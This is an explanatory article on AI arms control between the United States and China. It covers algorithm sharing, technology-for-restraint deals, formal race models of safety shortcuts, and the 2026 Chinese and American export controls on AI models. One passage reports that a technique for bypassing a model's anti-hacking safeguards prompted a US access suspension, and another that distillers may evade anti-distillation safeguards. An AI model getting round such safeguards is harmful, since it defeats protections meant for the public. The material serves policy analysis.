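# Arms control through sharing or restricting AI technology among rival states

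## What can rival states share or restrict, and what would that achieve?

Arms control through sharing or restricting AI technology is a group of proposals for limiting artificial intelligence (AI) competition between rival states. Some would make AI methods common property, so that states compete only over chips, energy, data and people. Under others, the leading state trades technology for a rival's restraint, or both sides agree to develop less than they could. The proposals mainly concern the United States and China, which are far ahead of all other countries in AI. The state ahead is the *leader* and the state behind is the *follower* (some papers prefer "laggard"). In formal models of the race, the prize is *transformative AI*, the breakthrough that gives a lasting advantage to whoever reaches it first.

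### The inputs to AI power

In this debate, *algorithms* usually means the methods, code and know-how that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training produces *model weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, even without knowing how its makers trained it. The other inputs, called *non-algorithmic factors*, are chiefly computing power, energy, data and skilled people. Computing power, or *compute*, comes mostly from specialised chips.

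A training method is very easy to copy. If an American laboratory shares one with a Chinese laboratory, both have it, and the American laboratory cannot take it back if relations worsen. A chip can serve only one owner at a time, so a state that exports a thousand chips has a thousand fewer at home. Chips can also be counted. The research group Epoch AI tracks which companies own the world's leading AI chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026), but nobody could track ideas in the same way.

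Model weights are easy to pass on, even though they are expensive to produce. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) describes leading models that take thousands of chips several weeks to train but need far less compute afterwards. It gives the example of LLaMA, which leaked onto the message board 4chan although Meta had tried to limit access to it. Developers also release weights on purpose. Anyone may download these *open-weight models*, though their training methods and data may stay secret. Users can remove the models' safeguards, and *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*, a Semafor column of July 2026, calls it futile to enforce a ban on Chinese open-weight models. An open-weight release shares only the finished model, so a state that wanted to share its algorithms would have to publish much more.

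Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance at classifying images halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021, which comes to a sixteenth after three years. A state that shares its algorithms therefore lets its rival do more with the chips it already has, so sharing software has some of the same effect as sharing hardware.

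### Arms control, export control and confidence-building

*Arms control* is mutual restraint between rivals, by treaty or tacit understanding, in developing, holding or using a military capability. Lamberth and Scharre's examples range from the New START treaty, which limited numbers of nuclear weapons, to the unwritten restraint of the United States and the Soviet Union in deploying neutron bombs. They argue from the historical record that the legal form matters little and that states comply mostly because they fear a rival will respond to a violation in kind.

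An *export control* is a state's restriction on sending technology abroad. It needs no agreement from the rival, as when the United States cut off sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A *confidence-building measure*, such as a hotline, is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what they build. A *technology-sharing pact* is a form of arms control in which the leader hands over some technology and the follower gives up pursuing another in return. Any agreement that limits what states do raises the problem of *verification*, which is how one party checks that another is keeping its word.

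AI is harder to limit than warheads, mainly because states would have to give up more. A government that dismantles a warhead loses only military power. AI is *dual-use*, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes, and *general-purpose*, like electricity, so giving it up would also mean giving up gains in medicine, research and ordinary business. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". They also find that arms control has succeeded most often with weapons of modest military value. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, while nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive, remain. Many militaries expect AI to be decisive, so in this respect it is closer to nuclear weapons than to chemical ones.

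Checking compliance is the other difficulty. A "smart" weapon can look like a "dumb" one, and a state can change the software after inspectors leave. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military forms are so closely integrated that monitoring one would expose a state's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Lamberth and Scharre still think states could ban particular military uses if the bans are clear and compliance can be checked. Such bans would not affect the general AI race, since a model that is good at writing commercial software can also look for weaknesses in an enemy's software.

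### Four options

The proposals differ in what changes hands and in how much of the rivalry they leave standing.

| Option | What each side gives | What it receives | Rivalry that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish algorithms to all | Its secret methods and code; the leader gives most | Everyone else's methods, and less fear of a hidden breakthrough | Chips, energy, data and skilled people |
| Trade technology for restraint | The leader gives some technology; the follower gives up a line of development | The leader gets a rival's restraint; the follower gets benefits it would otherwise have to develop itself | Everything outside the bargain |
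| Share only safety methods | Techniques for testing and controlling AI systems | A lower risk of an accident in the rival's laboratories | Nearly all of it, including the race for stronger models |
| Restrict development on both sides | Some speed, or some kinds of system | The rival's restraint, and time to make systems safe | Whatever the agreement still permits, and the race after it ends |

Publishing algorithms might work by removing the advantage a laboratory gets from keeping a new training method secret. Advantage would then depend on things that are slow to build and hard to hide, such as data centres and their power supplies, which are visible from the air. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned that openness may instead tighten a race by bringing the competitors closer together.

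A leading state could offer a rival AI technology in exchange for restraint, much as states that renounced nuclear weapons were offered civilian reactor technology. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that might persuade a rival to accept the status quo rather than attack the leader's AI programme. The rival would have to believe that the technology is worth more than what it gives up, and the leader would have to believe that sharing it will not help the rival pull ahead.

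Sharing safety methods requires the smallest concessions from either side, because each has a selfish reason to want the other's systems under control. Mutual restriction requires the largest, and is the only one of the four options that directly slows both states.

### From Shulman to the present debate

The idea of arms control for AI itself, rather than for robot weapons, goes back at least to *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009). An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design their own successors and technical progress speeds up enormously. Several writers had called for regulation to slow the approach to an intelligence explosion. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman examined how controlling intelligent software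 differs from controlling nuclear weapons.

In a 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong described differences between AI and nuclear weapons, starting with the value of a lead. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so the American monopoly lasted four years. In an intelligence explosion, a much shorter lead could count for more. If AI made research twenty times faster, a state six months ahead would gain ten years' worth of progress at the old rate before its rival began. Shulman and Armstrong thought that a gap of many technological generations might let the leader safely disarm even a nuclear-armed rival.

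They also argued that accidents threaten everyone while only the winner gains from coming first, so each racer has reason to take risks at the others' expense. Both points make agreement more valuable than it was for nuclear weapons. But compliance would be harder to verify, because bomb-making requires rare materials and large equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Checking on that research would mean what they called "incredibly intrusive monitoring". Punishment would also be harder. States can impose sanctions on a state caught cheating on a nuclear agreement, but sanctions might not work against one that had secretly completed an intelligence explosion.

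The claim about military dominance is the most disputed part of this argument. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that advanced AI will not make a disarming first strike reliable, because the attacker cannot rehearse it and the defender can use decoys, isolated networks and other means of delivery. Mueller adds that belief may matter more than fact, because a state that fears such a strike could attack first even if the fear is baseless. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that most AI-driven discoveries will spread rapidly to rivals, leaving the leader only a short time to turn them into lasting strength.

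As early as 2013, Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* raised doubts about arms control, citing Ted Greenwood's 1986 finding that no agreement had stopped the United States from making a technical advance that it wanted and was able to make. The essay also argued that secrecy between rivals has an unclear net effect on risk, because they withhold both safety insights and insights that would make AI more powerful, which slows progress on both.

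By the autumn of 2026 the argument had moved to "pacing", the deliberate slowing of work on the most advanced models. In September the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged Washington and Beijing to define urgent safety concerns together and share AI research. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argued that China must match any American slowdown with restraint of its own. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, concluded that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead, partly because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argues that democracies that slow down by more than their lead will fall behind. Qian objects in *Why the US May Never Feel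 Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington seems able to say how large a lead would be enough.

### The United States and China in December 2026

The strongest public model is American. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index on 3 December and ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had already reached. Kimi was 64 days behind that model when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. China is ahead among open-weight models, as the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier.

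Three months is at the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The gap is wider for some abilities than on general indices. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. All these estimates also rest on public models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. Dan Wang's figure of six to nine months, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, is therefore a better estimate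 of the gap than three.

The gap in compute is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate of about 16 to one by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, but this compares only the top laboratories on each side and includes chips that the Chinese ones rent abroad. Chinese production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026.

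China does better on some other inputs, though less than the totals suggest. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that power is of little use for AI without advanced chips. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and a growing number stay there to work. But many of those who left have not come back. Qian notes that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025.

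Chinese laboratories are closer behind American ones than their limited compute would suggest. The Institute for Progress calculates that, on past trends, America's advantage in compute alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It attributes about six and a half months of the difference between that and the actual lead to *distillation*, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, though the evidence for that figure is scarce and several Chinese laboratories deny relying on the practice. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is larger still, because a follower can also read published research, buy older training data cheaply or steal secrets. Much American know-how therefore already reaches China without any promise of restraint in return, which weakens America's bargaining position in any deal over technology. New safeguards may reduce this flow. Anthropic's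 early figures suggest that they have cut the data distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99%, but the company expects attackers to find ways around them.

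## Would open algorithms calm the race or tighten it?

The case for openness is that if every new training method became public at once, a state would gain little by finding one first and would have less reason to fear that a rival was hiding one. The American company OpenAI began with a similar idea in December 2015. Its founders planned to spend up to $1 billion on research for non-commercial uses that could be widely shared (Fortune, 2015). In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) quotes one of them, Elon Musk, as arguing that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would have its powers alone. Musk was talking about people, but an agreement between states to publish their algorithms would apply the same reasoning to governments.

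Bostrom adds two arguments for sharing. Developers who expect to benefit from AI even if someone else builds it first have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. Sharing also lets outside experts examine the work. This may help safety more than performance, because a laboratory soon finds out if its system performs badly but can go on believing that a dangerous system is safe.

Sharing may also hurt the leader less than it seems. In 2019, Léveillé's *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition* urged the US Defense Department to publish its algorithms and some of its data, because the top AI systems tend to perform about equally well. In the 2017 round of ImageNet, a public image-recognition contest, 29 of 38 entries were more than 95% accurate at classifying objects. In a contest to fool image classifiers, the top five of 91 entries scored between 75% and 78%. A rival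 that took the Pentagon's algorithms would therefore do only slightly better than it could with public ones. Secrets did not last long either. OpenAI withheld a model in February 2019, and by August two recent graduates had built a similar one and posted it online.

Léveillé made an exception for a government far ahead of the public research community, but thought that case unlikely. The exception better fits the leading American companies in 2026, which keep their best methods secret. China's Kimi K3 fell far short of the top American models in the July tests on browser flaws, so publishing the methods behind those models could reveal a lot to rivals.

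### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers can then work close to the frontier, since none has to discover everything for itself, and the leader's margin shrinks.

A small lead makes it hard to pause. Bostrom supposes that developers need six months to build and test some part of a control method, and that they can start only once the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead will end up five months behind if its nearest rival does not wait. A six-month delay would use up most or all of America's present lead over China.

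A close race also makes it hard for a developer to accept a safer system that performs worse. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, the developer may have to choose between safety and first place. With a long lead, it could use the slow version while it looked for a better control method, or try to reach an agreement that keeps the unsafe versions out of use.

The number of competitors also matters, because even one that goes ahead without safeguards could cause harm. If each competitor independently had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 19% with two competitors and 88% with twenty. A larger group would also find it harder to agree on restraint.

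Bostrom doubts some people's hope that many AI systems, none much stronger than the rest, would keep one another in check. Developers who share their code are likely to build similar systems, which may all have the same flaw.

As Musk hoped, openness makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Bostrom accepts this but sees a danger in spreading power too widely. Advanced AI might make it cheap to engineer a destructive microorganism while defence against it remained very expensive. The more independent actors had that ability, the more likely it would be that one of them used it. Coordination might also be easier if fewer actors held advanced AI.

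He gives less weight to how publishing affects the speed of research. Publishing saves laboratories from duplicating one another's work, but it also reduces the profit from a discovery and so the incentive to pay for research. The net effect could be to speed research up or slow it down, and he expects it to be modest.

A laboratory might avoid most of the drawbacks of openness by publishing now and stopping later, since ideas published long before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread anyway. But its rivals could not then count on a share of the final result, which was one of the main reasons for openness. A treaty would face the same difficulty. A state that can withdraw when the race becomes close has promised very little, but forbidding withdrawal would take away its ability to pause.

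### Why openness helps small groups

Openness could strengthen large players or small ones, depending on what limits AI progress. If the limit is hardware, equal access to algorithms favours whoever has the most computing power, but openness helps small groups if only a few ideas are missing. In a footnote, Bostrom shows why with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic.

Suppose an AI requires *k* ideas that nobody has had yet, and each researcher finds each idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found any particular idea with probability *p* = 1 − exp(−*ry*), and a group of *n* researchers who pool their results has found it with probability *q* = 1 − exp(−*rny*). Success requires all *k* ideas, so the lone researcher succeeds with probability *p*^*k* and the group with probability *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed.

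The figures below use *ry* = 0.1 and a group of ten. The last column gives the chance that at least one of the ten people succeeds if they all work separately and in secret.

| Missing ideas | Lone researcher | Group of ten | Group's advantage | Any of ten working separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times | 63% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | 293 times | 0.9% |

When three ideas are missing and everyone keeps secrets, each competitor has to find all three itself, and a ten-person laboratory is 293 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher. If others have already published two of the ideas, everyone needs only the last one, and the laboratory is 6.6 times as likely to succeed. Ten people working separately are then exactly as likely to produce a winner as the laboratory is.

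This means that publishing algorithms would narrow the gap between the United States and China, and would also let into the race companies and smaller states that could never have found all the ideas themselves but might find the last one. However, the model leaves out computing power. A small group with the final idea still has to train the system, and if only a few states can afford that, most of the newcomers drop out.

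### A model of the race

Bostrom's argument assumes that competitors in a close race will neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety they would give up. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

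A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. Armstrong and his colleagues look for the *Nash equilibrium*, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. It also loses *ε*/*n* from the extra risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. Teams therefore choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where the gain equals the loss, or complete safety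 if that figure exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

The next table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give for *μ* = 2, depending on what the teams know.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
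| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when skimping on safety would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety level is the gap between them divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

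Adding teams always increases the danger when capabilities are either completely unknown or completely public, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that last case, with *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas give a risk of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this situation, and the more teams there are, the less likely the winner is to be weak.

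Armstrong and his colleagues did not model the sharing of algorithms directly, but their variables suggest what it might do. Teams with the same methods differ less in capability, which lowers *μ*, and there may be more teams, which raises *n*. Both changes generally make the race more dangerous. But Armstrong and his colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust, which would lower the enmity between teams, *e*. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, safety depends on *μ* divided by *en*, so halving both the spread of capability and the enmity leaves a race between two teams no safer. On this reading, openness calms the race only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it narrows the differences in capability. Publishing code seems unlikely to do that while the United States and China are rivals in so much else.

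### Knowing a rival's level

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is worth a large risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager allow for luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). In their model, two states compete, and each one's chance of winning rises with its lead in net performance, meaning capability minus safety. The chance rises more steeply when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is higher. If state *i* has net performance *kᵢ* and its rival has *kⱼ*, state *i* wins with probability exp(*mkᵢ*)/(exp(*mkᵢ*) + exp(*mkⱼ*)). A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20.

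Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Two states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the follower has little hope of catching up and the leader has little need to hurry. If they discover that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. This second effect is stronger in a very decisive race, where a small advantage almost guarantees victory. In a less decisive race the first effect is stronger, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. In the paper's main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness rises above about 6.

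Historical examples suggest that openness can either calm a race or tighten it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Openness about numbers might have avoided that race. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 intensified competition by revealing a narrow Soviet lead, which led Washington to speed up a satellite programme it had treated as a low priority. These cases are better evidence of how fast states raced than of how many safety precautions they dropped.

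The early history of the atomic bomb suggests that openness may depend on decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. American scientists began to conceal their work as a bomb came to seem feasible. If AI follows the same course, states will share most readily while the race is uncertain and stop sharing when it would matter most.

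Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then takes the full loss of speed from its own caution but provides only part of the overall safety, so it chooses to be less careful. When enmity is total and capabilities are unknown, a state that provides half of the overall safety is half as careful as one that provides all of it. Open algorithms could make this problem worse by putting dangerous systems within reach of more followers.

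All these results about information concern knowing how capable a rival is, which is different from having its methods. A laboratory can publish test scores that show how strong its model is without revealing how it trained the model, or publish its methods while concealing how many chips it has and what it has built with them. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat each state's capability as fixed, so revealing it changes only what the rival believes. Sharing methods changes what the rival can do. Under their model, if the United States showed China that it had a very long lead, both might slow down. If it also gave China the methods behind that lead, the gap would shrink and much of the reason to slow down would disappear.

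### Chinese open-weight models

The largest recent experiment in openness has come from China, the follower in the race, where companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai let anyone download many of their models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls this openness China's "secret sauce". By publishing their models' weights and designs, the companies gave up revenue but gained trust and users around the world. Some of their business is in the United States, where Z.ai sells access to its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reports that start-ups and research institutions worldwide now rely on the Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley's. Thorbecke thinks these users could suffer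 even more than the Chinese AI industry if Beijing cut off the supply.

These releases share only the finished model, which is well short of the openness that Bostrom analysed. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) points out that users do not necessarily get even an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute the model. Without the training data and the full method, a rival laboratory can study the model but cannot easily reproduce it. An American laboratory also has less to learn from a model that is months behind its own.

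So far, the effect of openness on the rivalry looks closer to Bostrom's prediction than to Musk's. ChinaTalk credits openness with making Chinese companies real competitors to the American laboratories. A follower can take customers from the leader by offering free models, which gives the leader more reason to hurry. This does not prove that either side has become less careful, or that the two would have competed less if the Chinese models had been closed.

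The Chinese releases are also a poor test of the case for sharing, which depends on the leader publishing so that nobody has to fear a hidden breakthrough. American laboratories have not done so, and China has as much reason for that fear as before. The releases do show that a follower may choose openness for commercial reasons, without any agreement, and may change its mind when its position improves.

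### Both governments tighten control

China began to reconsider in 2026. On 16 October, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export bans and restrictions. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, including large language models, AI agents, chip designs and computing clusters. By ChinaTalk's count, 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 would require a licence.

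For large models, the controls would apply to core technology such as weights and source code. The best-known threshold is 2 trillion parameters, which are the numbers that make up the weights. Shivam lists two alternatives, a training run of at least 10^26 computing operations and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. News reports disagree about how these tests combine with a rule on sensitive data. According to the American news outlet KSL, China would ban exports of models trained on sensitive national data and restrict exports of very large or world-leading ones. The Straits Times reports that the restriction would apply to a large model only if it was also trained on "important data". KSL's version fits better with a catalogue that separates bans from restrictions.

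Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max already exceed 2 trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion. More of China's leading models will exceed the threshold each year unless the ministries raise it.

The draft exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain, and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other exports involving open-source AI. Foreigners could still use the restricted models through websites and apps, but companies would need permission to transfer the technology itself or to install a restricted model on servers abroad.

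The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November, but they required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from the day they announced it. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. Chinese companies can therefore still publish powerful models, but registration gives the state a chance to stop them. The state could block only future models, because it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded. On Bostrom's argument, openness that a state can reverse in this way cannot reassure a rival.

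Beijing's stated reasons are to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but there is also a strategic explanation. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies in which China dominates world production, which gives it leverage over other countries. The trade publication Capacity, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Ministry of Commerce had consulted Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign downloads of model weights, as part of an effort to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technology and start-ups.

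The United States had gone further, though only for a few weeks. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The rule applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. It understood that officials were worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

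Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, calls the letter unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to overturn the order.

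On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

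Anthropic had never published the weights of these models, so the June letter withdrew access to a service, not to shared algorithms. China's draft controls the transfer of technology but lets foreigners use the service. Each government acted alone and did not ask the other for restraint. They were more willing to share information about danger. KSL reported that when China announced its draft, the two countries were making progress on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

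## Can rivalry be confined to chips, energy and data?

If the United States and China published their algorithms, they would still compete for chips, energy, data and skilled people. Limiting the contest in this way is attractive because chip factories and power stations are physical and take years to build. Each government could count what its rival had, estimate what it would have in two or three years, and worry less about a sudden surprise. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium, because states that secured uranium could regulate nuclear technology and limit its spread. But a state can copy a data set as easily as a program, and skilled people can move to the other side, so the case for limiting the contest this way rests mostly on compute.

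### Who gains from equal algorithms

Suppose that a state's AI capability equals its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. State A has 10 units of compute and state B has 2. One state's algorithms have an efficiency of 4, and the other's have an efficiency of 2.

| Who has the better algorithms | A's capability | B's capability | A's lead before sharing | A's lead after sharing |
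|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 × 4 = 40 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| State B | 10 × 2 = 20 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2.5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

After sharing, both states use the better algorithms, so A has a capability of 40 and B has 8, whichever of them invented the methods. Their capabilities now differ by the same 5 to 1 ratio as their compute. B gains from sharing if A had the better algorithms, but if B had them, it loses the only advantage that made up for its shortage of chips.

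The United States is in roughly A's position in the first row. Epoch AI estimates that it has about seven times China's compute, and its leading companies probably have better methods too. Sharing would shrink its lead but leave it well ahead. China would gain at first, but a permanent duty to publish could hurt it later if it made a breakthrough of its own. State B could overtake A only with algorithms more than five times as good as A's, which it could never have if it had to publish everything it found.

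The example is a simplification. Capability does not rise in proportion to compute, and each state may have methods the other lacks, in which case both would gain. The most doubtful assumption is that compute and algorithms are separate factors, so that a given algorithm is equally useful to both states.

### Many algorithms work better at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group trained small models with up to 29 million parameters, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute a model then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together made training 7.9 times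 more efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7.

Most of the remaining progress came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all leading language models now use. The gain grew with the amount of compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating this trend gives a gain of about 77 times at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017 and 352 times at those used in 2023. Together, the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data account for 88% of the progress that the group could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

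*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also found that the most important advances tend to depend on compute. When tested on a small model, such advances had no effect or made the model slightly worse, while other improvements helped at every size.

The worked example changes if an algorithm's benefit grows with compute. Suppose both states start with an efficiency of 1, and a new method multiplies a state's capability by the square root of its compute, a figure chosen only for illustration. The method raises State A's capability from 10 to about 32, and B's from 2 to about 2.8. If A invents the method and keeps it secret, A leads by 16 to 1, and sharing cuts this to 11 to 1. If B invents it, A leads by only 3.5 to 1 until B shares it, and by 11 to 1 afterwards. When both states have the method, A's lead in capability is therefore larger than its 5 to 1 lead in compute.

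That state is also more likely to discover such methods. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, an improvement that matters at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a laboratory with few chips could test the right idea and reject it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from tiny models to vastly larger training runs, and they did not study anything introduced after 2023, including the models that "reason" at length before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used Meta's early LLaMA models to estimate efficiency gains of four to eight times a year, much faster than the 2.1 times a year in the Gundlach study. The paper had too little data to test whether the gains depended on scale, but both studies that did test this found that the biggest advances depended on it.

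### Compute also produces algorithms

Laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour and *C* is research compute. If states A and B had the same number of researchers, A's fivefold advantage in compute would make its software improve about 2.1 times as fast as B's. If AI systems did all the research, labour would also depend on compute, and A's software could improve five times as fast.

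A single exchange of algorithms would therefore equalise the two states only temporarily. To keep them equal, A would have to publish each new discovery promptly, and B would have to trust that A was not holding anything back.

AI systems already do part of this research. METR, an independent evaluator, measured the effect at one leading company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data on unreleased models and interviews with about 15 staff. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years of progress in one. METR thought AI use in research probably explained most of the acceleration, though AI mainly assisted staff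 and did little research on its own. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute for the next 12 months, but its view of these had changed several times during the study.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A rival that tracked only Anthropic's training compute would have missed a doubling in the rate of progress. This undermines one of the main attractions of competing over physical things, that each side can see how advanced the other is.

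Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%, because Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute for experiments as AI made them faster. If Tadepalli is right, a rival that could count research chips would have had some warning. But under either estimate, a state with more chips and better models finds new algorithms faster, so competition over chips again becomes competition over algorithms.

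### What publication leaves out

A laboratory could publish all its code and still keep much of what makes the code useful, including practical skill. The Gundlach group found it almost impossible to enlarge a transformer with an older training procedure beyond a certain batch size (the amount of data a model processes at each step). It also notes that researchers took many years to work out how best to scale transformers up. Someone who has already made the mistakes can save a rival a great deal of compute, but little of that experience appears in the code.

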